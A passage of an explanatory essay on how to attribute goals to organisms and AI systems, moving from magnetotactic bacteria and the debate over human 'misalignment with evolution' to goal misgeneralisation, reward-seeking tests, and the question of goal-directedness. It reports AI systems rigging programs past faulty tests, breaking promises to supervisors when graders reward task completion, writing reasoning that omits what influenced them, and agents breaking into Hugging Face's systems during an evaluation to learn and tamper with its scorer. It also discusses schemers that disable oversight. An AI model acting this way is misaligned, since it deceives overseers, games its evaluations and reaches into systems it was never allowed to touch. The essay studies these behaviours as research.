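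In *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, Barandiaran and Rama propose a more definite source of goals. A living thing has to keep rebuilding itself or it will fall apart, and each of its parts depends on the others. The heart's function is to pump blood at a suitable rate because the liver, lungs and veins need it to do so to keep going. This explanation doesn't refer to ancestors. If someone assembled a living cell atom by atom, its parts would have functions as soon as they began to maintain one another, whereas on an account based on selection they would have none, because the cell would have no history.

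For animals with nervous systems, Barandiaran and Rama add that habits also maintain themselves and depend on each other. They require a goal-directed animal to start an action in relation to a goal, adjust the action or change strategy when something interferes, and stop in a way that makes sense, for example by moving on after success or giving up when the goal is out of reach. Goals can serve further goals, and an error shows up as a failure of coordination between goals.

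Self-maintenance is a good candidate goal because a biologist can specify it without watching what the organism does. It also leads to different predictions than fitness does. When an *E. coli* cell bursts to release a toxin against a rival strain, it stops maintaining itself but may help its relatives. A biologist who takes self-maintenance as the goal has to treat the bursting as a breakdown or attribute the goal to something larger than the cell, such as the colony. If the biologist chooses the colony only for the cells that burst, they are adjusting the goal to fit the behavior they observed.

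### Bacteria with compass needles

The several candidates for what an organism pursues often form a chain, each leading to the next. The philosopher Fred Dretske provided the standard example in 1986. Some aquatic bacteria contain tiny magnets that line them up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the field slopes downwards towards magnetic north, so a cell that swims north along it also swims down. This takes it away from the surface, where the water contains oxygen that is poisonous to the bacteria in Dretske's example.

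Such a cell's goal could be magnetic north, water without oxygen, survival or more copies of its genes. We can name all four without looking at where the cell swims. In its normal surroundings, the cell achieves each of the last three by achieving the one before it, so its success there is evidence for all four. Wright's account doesn't rule any of them out either. The cell swims as it does because doing so tended to take its ancestors north, and also because it tended to take them away from oxygen, keep them alive and leave them with more descendants.

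Changing a cell's surroundings can distinguish between its candidate goals. The table shows which way a competent cell would swim if it had each goal. In the last column, swimming down would kill the cell but save many of its relatives.

| Candidate goal | Magnetic field reversed | Poison in the deep water | Death below saves relatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Magnetic north | Up | Down | Down |
| Water without oxygen | Down | Down | Down |
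| Survival | Down | Not down | Not down |
| Gene copies | Down | Not down | Down |

Dretske discussed what happens when someone reverses the field with a bar magnet. The cell follows the magnet up into oxygen-rich water that will kill it. A cell from the southern hemisphere would do the same if moved north, because its magnets point the other way and it swims towards magnetic south. To predict an individual cell's next movement, we should therefore use the direction of the field and ignore the oxygen.

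But suppose a biologist has studied these bacteria only in the north and wants to predict what they are like in Australia. If their goal is magnetic north, the southern ones should also swim north, which would take them up to the surface, whereas if their goal is water without oxygen, they should swim south. The more distant goal gives the right answer here because the question is about what selection has produced in a new place. It would also better predict what happened to the descendants of a northern population in southern waters, provided some survived long enough to evolve.

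Dretske used the example to ask when a simple system can be said to make a mistake. The cell that follows the bar magnet has made a fatal mistake if its magnets are there to indicate where there is no oxygen, but no mistake if they are there to indicate magnetic north or the direction of the surrounding field. So we can't work out the cell's goal from its mistakes, because whether it has made a mistake depends on the goal.

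Desmond and Huneman raise a related worry about taking goals literally. Whether a purpose seems to cause a behaviour can depend on how much detail we use to describe them, and they argue that this should not happen if purposes were real causes. The bacteria suggest a less drastic conclusion, that someone who asks for "the" goal of the bacterium has to say whether they want to predict a cell's movements or the evolution of its lineage. Both the direction of the field and the absence of oxygen are real, and they predict the movements and the evolution respectively.

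People also pursue some goals as a means to others. Someone drives to the airport to catch a plane, and catches the plane to visit a friend. If the airport closes, we can see which goal matters more by watching whether they take the train. The bar magnet is the equivalent test for the bacterium, and the cell keeps following the field even when the field no longer leads to what it used to.

### Are humans misaligned with evolution?

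The same confusion about levels appears in a dispute among AI safety researchers, who call a system misaligned if it pursues something other than what its makers intended. Nate Soares and others cite humans as a precedent. They argue that selection favoured inclusive fitness in our ancestors but produced humans who invented condoms, so AI training may also produce systems that don't pursue what their developers trained them for.

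Soares (2022), in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, supports the claim about humans with offers that a real fitness maximiser would accept. One is to have your enjoyment of beautiful scenery replaced with a calculation that serves your genes better. Another is to die now if something made of your atoms would then spread your genes as effectively as possible. Most people would refuse both. They would also go on loving their children if the children somehow moved to bodies without genomes. This is good evidence that individual people care about things that used to go together with fitness, and that they usually keep those things when the two no longer go together, even in imagined cases.

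In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell (2023) draws the opposite lesson from human history. He measures success by the number of copies of human genes, and says that if a typical great ape species scores 1, humans score more than 10,000. He accepts that many individuals fail to reproduce, but considers this irrelevant because evolution always works by trying many variants, most of which fail. If intelligence usually led a species to stop reproducing, we might have expected to find the ruins of earlier civilisations whose builders died out.

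The missing ruins are weak evidence. As far as we know, no other species has reached that stage, so we have only one case. As Cannell acknowledges, we would also not be here to discuss it if our own lineage had failed in this way.

A critic who writes as TekhneMakre objected that Cannell had chosen the wrong quantity. Selection within a species favours genes that become more common relative to their alternatives, whether or not their total number of copies grows. Suppose that carriers of a certain gene always have 10% more offspring than non-carriers, but that the gene also harms everyone. If p is the proportion of carriers, each non-carrier has 1.2 − 0.4p offspring. When the gene is rare, non-carriers have 1.2 and carriers 1.32. The gene spreads until everyone has it, and then each individual has only 0.88, so the population shrinks by 12% every generation. The gene is then at its maximum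 frequency, even though its total number of copies is falling towards zero.

Cannell answered that selection also acts between groups and species, which tends to suppress genes of this kind. TekhneMakre agreed, but thought such selection had contributed very little to the design of humans compared with selection within the species. Cannell also said that his argument did not depend on the exact measure, because humans do well by any reasonable one.

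TekhneMakre's sharpest criticism was of how Cannell chose the target. If we use retrospective attribution, taking an extreme outcome of a search and then saying the search was for that outcome all along, we will never find any misalignment. Cannell's defence is that number of copies is a standard idea in biology, which anyone could have proposed before there were eight billion people. But he weakens this defence by warning readers to be careful with any definition of fitness that doesn't rank the currently most successful species first. Someone who follows that advice will reject any measure by which humans fail. One commenter suggested total body mass instead, by which cattle beat humans, though only because we breed them for food. Each measure that a person would have accepted adds to N, the number of candidate goals.

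The two discussed the question further in *Are humans misaligned with evolution?* (2023). TekhneMakre proposed judging individuals by what they could achieve if they tried. Few men are keen to donate sperm, although it is an easy way to have more biological children, and many couples who could raise a child avoid having one. Cannell mentioned men who go to great lengths to donate, and a few people have broken the law to father more children. TekhneMakre accepted that some of these people count as pursuing fitness, but thought they were rare. Cannell replied that for evolution it makes no difference whether someone fails to reproduce by choice or by dying young.

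Whether a childless person chose to be childless doesn't affect which genes become more common, but it is strong evidence of what that person was pursuing. It can all be true that a gene spread, that its carriers don't care about spreading it, and that the species is numerous. These claims are about different things, so each needs its own test. We would test the first by the gene's frequency, the second by what the carriers do when offered more descendants, and the third by the size of the species' population.

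During the dialogue, TekhneMakre came to think that "misaligned" was the wrong word. To be misaligned with someone's values, an agent has to act against what they want for the future, and evolution wants nothing. Soares says the same. TekhneMakre therefore proposed "selection-misaligned" for an agent that pursues one thing when the process that produced it selected for another. He thinks humans are selection-misaligned, and that the original argument needs only this. The new term is better because we can find out what a process selected for without supposing that it had a goal.

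Sotala (2023), in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target*, argues that selection does not select for fitness. He imagines breeding pale moths from a population of 100, which has 120 copies of a gene variant for pale colour and 80 of one for dark colour. All the pale moths breed, along with three quarters of the intermediate ones and half of the dark ones, and each moth that breeds contributes 100 copies of the gene to the next generation. That generation has 5,400 copies of the pale variant and 2,600 of the dark one. Dividing by the original numbers gives the pale variant a fitness of 45 and the dark variant a fitness of 32.5. Sotala points out that the breeder was selecting for colour, and that the fitness figures measure how strong that selection was.

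In nature, the trait that selection favours changes over time. Dark moths became common in English cities when soot blackened the surroundings, and pale ones returned when the air became cleaner. Sotala concludes that selection has no constant target that the minds it produces could inherit. We should expect humans to want the particular things that selection favoured, such as sex, children and their children's safety, and on the whole they do.

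His point about breeding is convincing because a breeder has a colour in mind, but it works less well for the wild moths. A biologist who asks which colour will leave more descendants can predict the change in both directions by finding out which moths the birds fail to see, while someone who says the target was dark colour can predict only one. Fitness is common to both episodes, so it is still useful for predicting what selection will favour next.

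Selection can make a population worse at reproducing. In a textbook example that Sotala uses, some bushes evolve trunks and shade their neighbours. The tall plants take over, but once they all have trunks they shade each other, and each has less energy left for fruit. The average number of offspring falls, although selection favoured the fitter plant at every step. We therefore cannot count on a recovery like that of *E. coli* on glycerol when the members of a population compete by harming each other.

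Sotala also questions whether contraception marks a break with what selection favoured. People limited their families long before modern contraception, sometimes by killing or neglecting infants. Foragers, for whom children are a burden, have tended to have fewer than farmers, who can use children as workers. He suggests that humans evolved to weigh children against other things, and that people in rich countries still do. This explains small families without supposing that an old link between sex and reproduction suddenly failed. It is also what we would expect of adaptation-executers, who keep weighing things in the way they inherited, whether or not this still helps spread their genes.

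Some inherited targets have persisted even though our surroundings have changed. *Evolution did a surprising good job at aligning humans...to social status* points out that people still recognise and pursue status, whether it comes from money, technical skill or success in war. Status probably helped our ancestors to reproduce, and it seems to have been easier for selection to build into a brain than the concept of inclusive fitness. As with the magnetic bacteria, we can predict behaviour from the nearer target, in this case status, even where pursuing it no longer increases inclusive fitness.

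In the discussion of Cannell's essay, one reader argued that groups with high birth rates will replace groups with low ones, so later generations may want children more. If so, fitness will predict fairly well where the human population is going, even though hardly anyone alive today is aiming for that outcome. Another reader replied that culture now changes too quickly for selection to keep up.

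## The training objective as the AI counterpart of fitness

Developers write the training objective of an AI system, so they can read it before training starts and, if they dislike the result, change it and train again. Biologists, by contrast, had to work out inclusive fitness from the theory of selection, and they still define it in several ways. They can change which traits raise a bacterium's fitness, for example by changing its food, but they cannot make natural selection favour something other than reproduction.

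Knowing an AI system's training objective removes most doubts about what its training favoured, and in that respect AI systems should be an easier case for goal attribution than wasps. But we can't infer what a trained system pursues from what its training favoured, just as we can't infer that people pursue fitness from the fact that selection produced them.

### What a developer can name in advance

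The training objective is either a loss, which training reduces, or a reward, which training increases. One example of a loss is a measure of how badly a language model predicts the next word of a text. Large language models usually train first on a loss and then on rewards, so one model can have several training objectives.

An organism's fitness affects which genes the next generation carries, but a reward changes the system that earned it. In this respect, a reward is more like the food a rat gets for pressing a lever. Rewards also usually stop when training ends. A deployed assistant may answer questions for a year without anyone calculating a reward, so someone who proposes "high reward" as its goal has to say what that means after training. It might mean the score that the training code would have given.

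Another candidate is the developer's written specification of how the system should behave. It can differ from the reward even when the same people wrote both. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy point out in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that reward functions often mix what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. A developer who wants reliable software may reward programs for passing tests, because passing usually indicates reliability. Someone who knows exactly what this reward is may still misjudge what the developer wanted, a problem that doesn't arise with fitness because nobody intended anything by it.

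A specification written beforehand also differs from one that researchers reconstruct from a model's behaviour. *From personas to intentions towards a science of motivations* calls such a reconstruction "inverse constitution learning" and describes it as the counterpart of inverse reinforcement learning. Researchers would need to test the reconstructed specification on new behaviour, as they would an objective inferred from a cell's fluxes.

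The user's task is a third candidate. The user states it before the system acts, so it doesn't depend on the system's behaviour, but it changes from one conversation to the next. We can attribute it as a goal only by saying that the system pursues whatever task its current user sets.

Finally, the goal might be to be kept and deployed. This candidate is the most like fitness, because developers train many versions of a model and discard most of them. Whether a version is deployed depends on how good its rivals are and on everything else that affects the developers' choice, including cost, safety tests and the opinions of staff, and nobody writes all of this down. If "what gets a model deployed" just means whatever the deployed model did, the goal is as trivial as fitness defined by the number of descendants. To avoid this, someone has to list the criteria for release before seeing how the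 model behaves.

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, explains why a single system can have so many candidate goals. According to Aristotle, an oak grows and reproduces by its own nature, whereas a bed is for sleeping on only because people make and use it for that. Fourie treats AI systems as artefacts like the bed, but with many levels, from the hardware to the institution that runs the service. People can impose a different end at each level, and these ends can conflict. This account helps describe what people want from a system, but whether the system's behaviour is directed at any of those ends is a separate question, as the weapon that pursues innocent people showed.

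Suppose an assistant writes programs and receives a reward of 1 for each program that passes all the automated tests. The user wants a program that works. The specification also requires the assistant to report any problem it finds. The table shows what a competent assistant would produce if it had each goal. A "rigged" program contains special code to get past a faulty test that a correct program would fail.

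| Candidate goal | All tests are sound | One test is faulty and nobody reads the code | One test is faulty and reviewers discard models that rig programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| High reward | Correct program | Rigged program | Rigged program |
| The user's task | Correct program | Correct program | Correct program |
| The specification | Correct program | Correct program and a warning | Correct program and a warning |
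| Being kept and deployed | Correct program | Rigged program | Correct program |

If all the tests in training were sound, the developer would see only the first column of results, which is the same for every goal.

### Why a low loss fits several goals

In a simple form of reinforcement learning, the training algorithm adjusts the system's parameters, θ, after each attempt. For each action a that the system took in a situation s, the adjustment is

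change in θ = step size × R × ∇ log π(a | s).

Here R is the total reward that followed, π(a | s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in situation s, and ∇ gives the direction of parameter change that raises the logarithm of this probability fastest. If R is positive, the system becomes more likely to take the same action in that situation, and usually in similar ones. The formula has terms for the action and the reward that followed, but none for the action's purpose.

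Suppose the reward is a coin that always lies at the right-hand end of a video game level. A system that heads for the coin and a system that heads right make the same moves and collect the same rewards, so observing more of their successes doesn't help us tell them apart.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, call an outcome like "head right" a proxy, meaning that it goes together with the reward in training but may not do so elsewhere. They expect systems to learn a proxy when it is simpler than the intended objective or provides more frequent feedback. A similar problem arises in inverse reinforcement learning, where many rewards fit the same behaviour. But here the problem affects the training algorithm as well as the observer, because the rewards do not favour a system that pursues the intended objective over one that pursues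 the proxy.

### The coin at the end of the level

The game in this example is CoinRun, which *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* introduced in 2018. The character starts on the far left and has to get past obstacles and enemies. In the paper, the goal of each level is to "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level". Only the coin earns a reward, so the designers' intention is clear, but their description also fits the goal of reaching the end of the level.

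Langosco and colleagues trained agents on 100,000 computer-generated levels for 200 million time steps. Each level had a coin next to the wall at the right-hand end, which gave a reward of 10. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was in a random reachable place. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they generally ignored the coin and carried on to the end.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it quite often. In a later replication, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent collected the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. Against that baseline, getting the coin is worth only about 0.85 bits. The paper suggests that the trained agent's small advantage could come from being better at avoiding hazards.

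Langosco and colleagues call this kind of failure goal misgeneralisation. The agent gets little reward in the new surroundings because it competently pursues something else. This differs from a failure of capability, in which the agent dies or gets stuck, and from a badly chosen reward, which an agent can collect in full while doing something its designers didn't want. Their formal definition requires that the reward be low and that, by Orseau and colleagues' calculation, the behaviour be more likely to come from an agent than from a device. Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on artificial paths through a grid. The calculated probability of coming from an agent was 0.9999 for a path to the target's former location and about 0.07 for a path that wandered at random until it met a memorised route.

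The test gave good evidence against the coin, the target specified in advance, but weaker evidence for any particular replacement. The agents' behaviour fits both "move right" and "go to the wall at the end". To decide between these, Langosco and colleagues let the character pass through the end wall. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, as "move right" predicts.

During training, one part of the same system, the actor, chooses the moves, while another, the critic, estimates how much reward will follow. The critic's estimates were highest when the character was at the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. An investigator who had looked only at the critic would have predicted that the agent would stop at the wall. Examining the mechanism can therefore mislead us too, unless we know which part controls the behaviour.

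Two other games show that an agent's target can be ambiguous or only a means to the reward. In one, an agent trained to reach a yellow line in a maze then had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time, though the training reward didn't settle whether colour or shape mattered. In the other game, the agent was rewarded for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Langosco and colleagues trained it with twice as many chests as keys and tested it with twice as many keys as chests. In the test, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

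Developers can prevent some of these failures because they control the training. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin randomly in just 2% of the training levels, the agents pursued it much more reliably. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins scattered over the rightmost 20% of the level learned to find them anywhere. In both cases, some training levels required more than heading for the end.

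### Language models and their graders

This remedy doesn't work when the proxy is reward itself. A developer can move the coin away from the wall so that reaching the wall no longer earns the reward. But a system that pursues reward will do well in any training situation the developer devises, provided it judges correctly what will be rewarded.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested language models for reward-seeking. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader (the process that scores its outputs) and its beliefs about what the grader rewards guide its behaviour. When the grader rewards what the developers want, a model that follows the grader looks the same as one that follows the developers, so the researchers changed the models' beliefs about the grader.

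Researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents said that the grader preferred one style of programming and users preferred another. For the other copy, the preferences were reversed. The documents described only these preferences, not how AI models respond to them, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate. If a model follows the grader, its two copies should write programs in opposite styles, each matching what its documents said about the grader.

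Describing only the grader would not have been enough, because a model might infer that users want whatever the grader rewards. In early trials, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference. It learned from the documents that European law required a certain style, concluded that the leadership must agree, and adopted the style.

Højmark and colleagues first tried the full method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It identified the right target each time on short programming tasks. They then applied it to checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are versions of the model saved partway through training. The checkpoints came from a training run meant to improve capability, with no safety training.

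In one test, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking the promise. A late checkpoint broke it 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completing tasks, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points during training.

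This is much better evidence than a list of times the model cheated. The documents determined in advance which choice would count as following the grader, and the model could have ignored them. Both checkpoints read the same kind of material, so the result also fits a change during training better than a general tendency to believe documents. But the trend was stronger on some tasks than on others, and Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the situations they tested. They also cannot rule out that some other difference between the documents favoured one side.

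In about 5% of sampled training episodes, a monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity found signs that the model was taking a grader into account, even though neither the prompt nor the model's written reasoning mentioned grading. When researchers suppressed the representation of the grader in another of Anthropic's models, Claude Fable 5, the model behaved differently and earned less reward in training.

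Counts of cheating are weaker evidence about goals. IT Brew's *This AI safety org is tracking how each AI model 'cheats'* reports results from CheatBench, a test by the Center for AI Safety, in which the probability of cheating ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok. A model may take a shortcut because it expects the grader to reward the shortcut, or because similar shortcuts became habits during training. These explanations predict different behaviour if the model learned that the grader penalised the shortcut.

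### Does reward become the target?

The AI researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that we should not expect reward to become a system's target. If someone trains a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin, each press strengthens the computations that led to the action, such as recognising rubbish and moving towards it. If the robot later finds out about the button, it has no evident reason to press it, because its training strengthened computations about rubbish, not buttons.

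Turner also disputed the argument that training will produce systems that seek reward because it selects for systems that get a lot of it. If the robot always works in a blue room, training selects equally for robots that end up near blue walls while putting rubbish away, but nobody concludes that the robot's goal is to be near blue walls. The argument would also imply that evolution produced organisms that seek inclusive fitness, whereas organisms seem to be adaptation-executers.

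How far this applies depends partly on the training algorithm. Turner was writing about methods like the formula above, which use reward only to adjust the policy. *When is reward ever the optimization target* examines how narrow the exceptions are and cites the writer gwern's objection that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. The objection is easy to see for a system that predicts the future reward of each available action and picks the action with the highest prediction. Its choices depend on predicted reward just as a chess program's choices depend on the predicted result of the game.

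The example of the blue room does not show that reward-seeking is unlikely. Blue walls go with reward only in that room, but a system trained to clean rooms, write poems and solve mazes may learn that a high score is the one thing its tasks have in common. Turner accepted that broad training could have this effect. He has since added that language models have a concept of reward before reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen any reasoning about reward that they already do. He now considers reward-seeking more likely than he did in 2022.

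He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a system that mainly seeks the reward signal, and he has said what would prove him wrong. The system would have to choose more reward over completing the task more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, when the choice between the two is clear. It would also have to try to influence the signal, for example by tampering with it. He cites in support an experiment in which a Claude model altered its own reward function in only 8 of 33,000 trials.

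The o3 results don't meet this standard, because a model can break a promise to finish a task without giving up the task for reward. One of Højmark and colleagues' transcripts comes closer. The user asks for an odd number, and the model recognizes that the grader rewards even ones and disregards the user. But they picked this transcript as a striking example. Their definition of reward-seeking also includes a model that seeks a high score from the grader only as a means to something else, such as avoiding further modification. So the late checkpoint can be reward-seeking in their sense without being a counterexample to Turner's prediction.

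Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris approached the question through selection in 2025, with what they call the behavioural selection model. It asks which patterns of computation in a system would act during training in ways that lead to their own selection. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, describes three kinds:

- Fitness-seekers aim at influence in deployment, or at something that leads to it, such as reward.
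- Schemers aim at influence in deployment as a means to some other long-term goal.
- Kludges pursue a mixture of proxies that worked in training, such as flattering the user.

If one way of behaving in training is best for being selected, a reward-seeker, a schemer and a kludge will all behave that way. They may differ greatly after deployment. A schemer might disable oversight once this helps its long-term goal, whereas a kludge is unlikely to pursue an unprecedented strategy competently. The model gives a good reason to keep reward-seeking as a candidate, but it doesn't establish how likely each candidate is. The follow-up also notes that it leaves out how a system's motivations might change as it reflects, which could matter most.

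Some of the disagreement is about the word "goal". One proposal distinguishes revealed goals from internal goals. A revealed goal is one that an outside observer attributes to something because of how it persists or spreads, so even a growing ice crystal can have one. An internal goal is one that the system represents in its own model of the world. A worm with 302 neurons cannot have the internal goal of getting a job, because it has no concept of a job. On this view, internal goals develop because they serve the revealed one, so a model could have deployment as its revealed goal and helping users as its internal goal. This explains how Turner and those who emphasise selection can both be partly right.

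A system may also pursue a goal in some situations but not others. In a published dialogue, Gillen and mattmacdermott discuss an AI system that can carry out a six-month research project. The goal of finishing the project explains which experiments the system runs, and they discuss whether the system would also hack into a server to get more computing power. mattmacdermott thinks it might know how to do so without ever considering it, because a system can know about more things than it plans over. Gillen replies that original research constantly requires noticing what is missing and finding a way to get it, and that a system with this skill will probably apply it to computing power too. Someone who attributes a goal to such a system should therefore specify the situations in which the goal is supposed to apply before testing it in them.

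### Why the July agents broke in

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity evaluation when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* gives OpenAI's early account that the agents broke in to steal solutions to the test.

Three investigators then spent a total of six days at OpenAI and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, writes in a summary of the report that the agents' most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked so they could trick or tamper with it. Some agents joined to get solutions to particular tasks, and others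 to get credentials or shared infrastructure.

The investigators chose this explanation after the break-in, but they based it on more than its fit with that event. They also used what the agents had written while deciding whether to join, which could have supported the earlier account instead. But a model's written reasoning can leave out what influenced it. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) describes a 2025 experiment in which Anthropic's researchers gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time on average. DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

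The investigators also had too much material to read themselves. According to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026), they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, and were not confident that they would have noticed if it had lied. Hjalmar Wijk, another investigator, told The Indian Express (*After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*) that the agents' own reasoning often swayed the AI analysis. The explanation is plausible for these agents, but it needs a test that doesn't depend on their account of themselves.

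The goal attribution would have been an advance prediction only if someone had named the target before the agents ran and said what they would do when it and rival targets required different behavior. Researchers could still do this for a new run in a sealed simulation. They could give some agents a complete and accurate description of the scorer and others an equally long document about something irrelevant. If the agents mainly want to learn how the scorer works, those with the description should attempt far fewer break-ins. If they mainly want solutions, the description should make much less difference. The researchers should decide beforehand how large a drop would count as a success.

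Agents may learn about the scorer only as a means to a high score, just as Dretske's bacteria swim north to reach safer water. To test this, another group of agents could learn that nobody will score their work. If they pursue a high score, they should lose interest in both the scorer and the solutions. If they keep investigating the scorer anyway, they now pursue knowledge of it for its own sake, as the maze agent did with the keys it went on collecting.

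The Decoder reports that METR has called for investigations into how the motives behind such incidents arose from training. The developer's control over the training objective would help with these investigations. If the records show that earlier training rewarded agents for finding out how a task was scored, OpenAI could remove those rewards, train a new version and predict, before testing, that this version will investigate scorers less often.

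## Measuring how far an AI system pursues a stated goal

A developer who predicts that a retrained model will investigate scorers less often has to say by how much. The developer can't do this with a yes-or-no attribution, which also doesn't separate a system that pursues a goal with all its ability from one that makes little effort. AI researchers have therefore proposed several ways to score how far a system pursues a goal.

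### A score for a mouse

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, start from Dennett's idea that we are justified in attributing a goal to a system if doing so helps us predict its behaviour. They call their score maximum entropy goal-directedness, where entropy measures how much a policy leaves to chance.

The main example is a mouse with a piece of cheese to its left or right, each with probability ½. The mouse can tell which side the cheese is on and makes one move. To calculate its score, we first choose a decision to examine, here the direction of the move, and a utility function, here +1 for getting the cheese and −1 for missing it.

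Next, for each average utility that the mouse could achieve, we find the policy that achieves it while leaving as much as possible to chance. An average of 0.6, for example, requires the mouse to get the cheese 80% of the time. It could do this by always getting the cheese when it is on the left and getting it only 60% of the time when it is on the right. But a goal of getting cheese is no reason to favour the left, so the least committed policy goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 on both sides. For a single decision, all the least committed policies have the same form:

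probability of an action = e^(β × its utility) ÷ the sum of e^(β × utility) over all available actions.

The number β measures how strongly utility affects the choice. If β is 0, the mouse is equally likely to go either way. If β is log 2 (all logarithms in this example are natural), the two directions have weights of 2 and ½, so the mouse goes towards the cheese with probability 2 ÷ 2.5 = 0.8. As β increases, this probability approaches 1.

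Finally, we pick the β that best predicts the mouse's actual behaviour and compare its predictions with a uniform guess:

score = max over β of the average of [log π_β(action) − log(1/n)].

Here π_β(action) is the probability that the least committed policy gives to the action the mouse took, and n is the number of available actions. If a system makes several decisions, we add up the terms for all of them.

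For a mouse that goes towards the cheese 80% of the time, the best β is log 2. The average logarithm of the predicted probability is 0.8 × log 0.8 + 0.2 × log 0.2 = −0.50, compared with log ½ = −0.69 for the uniform guess, so the score is 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues suggest putting a minus sign on the score in such cases if we want to distinguish avoidance from pursuit.

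The score measures the evidence for a goal-directed policy over a random one. If the mouse goes towards the cheese in 16 of 20 trials, the odds favour the 80% policy over random movement by 1.6¹⁶ × 0.4⁴, or about 47 to 1. Lee and McShea's bacteria made 52.3% of their moves up the gradient, so if the candidate goal is to move uphill as often as possible, each move adds only about 0.001 to the score. If the moves were independent, 2,000 of them would add about 2.1, which corresponds to odds of roughly 8 to 1.

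Even with the goal fixed in advance, the observer still chooses β after seeing the behaviour. This matters little if we know the whole policy, but it inflates scores from a film. A mouse that moves at random will usually go one way slightly more often than the other, and the observer can choose a β that fits this imbalance. The error averages about 0.5 in total, however many trials we film, so it is negligible only if the film is long.

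A uniform guess is also an easy baseline to beat. If we treat the direction in which a ball rolls as its "decision", a ball in a bowl gets the maximum score for the goal of reaching the bottom. *Agents and Devices* handles this case better because it also compares the goal with a mechanical rule.

### One named goal or the best of many

Suppose another mouse always turns left, wherever the cheese is. It gets the cheese half the time and scores 0 for pursuing cheese, but it scores 0.69 under a utility function that values turning left for its own sake.

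MacDermott and colleagues allow for this kind of search because we may suspect that a system is optimising something without knowing what. Their example is a recommender system that may be trying to influence its users' preferences in some unknown direction. In such cases, they define the score as the highest that any utility function in a chosen class achieves.

How much this weakens the test depends on the class of utility functions. If utility can depend only on whether the mouse gets the cheese, the candidate goals are effectively getting it, avoiding it and being indifferent. The first two always give the same score and the third gives 0, so we gain nothing by choosing afterwards. If utility can depend on the situation and the action together, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score for some utility function, and the trivialisation problem returns. MacDermott and colleagues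 therefore recommend leaving the system's own actions out of the utility function. They say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it outputs would not be very insightful.

Even when the score ignores actions, a goal can still be chosen to fit the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues tested both versions of the score in CliffWorld, a grid of 4 by 10 squares in which an agent has to reach a corner without falling off a cliff, while wind sometimes blows it towards the edge. When they made an optimal policy move at random 10% of the time, it scored 2.4 for the reward it was designed to collect. They also used a neural network to search for the best-fitting utility function over the squares, and found one that scored 26.1. Reporting only the second score would greatly overstate how well the policy served its intended goal.

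The score tests a goal named in advance when the utility function is known. If we have only a class of utility functions, it is better suited to finding a candidate, which we then need to test on new behaviour. For a short list of N utility functions, we could correct the score by subtracting log(N), but a neural network can represent far too many for this to work.

New behaviour should include behaviour in new situations, because the score reflects only the situations the system met. On CoinRun's training levels, for example, an agent would have scored about equally well for reaching the coin and for reaching the end wall. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring behaviour after deliberately changing the environment might separate true goals from those that only correlated with them.

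### Does a model use the abilities it has?

A system may do badly on a task because it makes little effort or because it lacks the ability. To separate the two, Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, compare a model's result with what it could achieve by making full use of its relevant abilities:

goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) ÷ (result with full use of abilities − random result).

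In one task, a model has three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high, and has to build the tallest tower it can from two of them. It can measure each block any number of times, but each measurement has a random error of about 10%. For a block 8 centimetres high, the typical error is 0.8 centimetres, and averaging 16 measurements reduces it to 0.2 centimetres.

Everitt and colleagues tested how well each model could measure by separately asking it to estimate the height of a single block. They then simulated a model that made errors of the same size and picked the two blocks that seemed tallest. With five blocks, two picked at random have an average combined height of 15 centimetres, and the tallest two average 17.5. Suppose the simulated model averages 17.3, but the real model's towers average 16.9. The real model's goal-directedness is its improvement over random choice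 divided by the simulated model's improvement, which is 1.9 ÷ 2.3, or about 0.83.

In the second task, the model knew the blocks' heights and had to divide the blocks into two towers as close to equal in height as possible. In the third, it also had to build the towers. One action in five went wrong at random, and passages from Wikipedia sometimes appeared as distractions. The fourth task was the same as the third, except that the model had to measure the blocks first.

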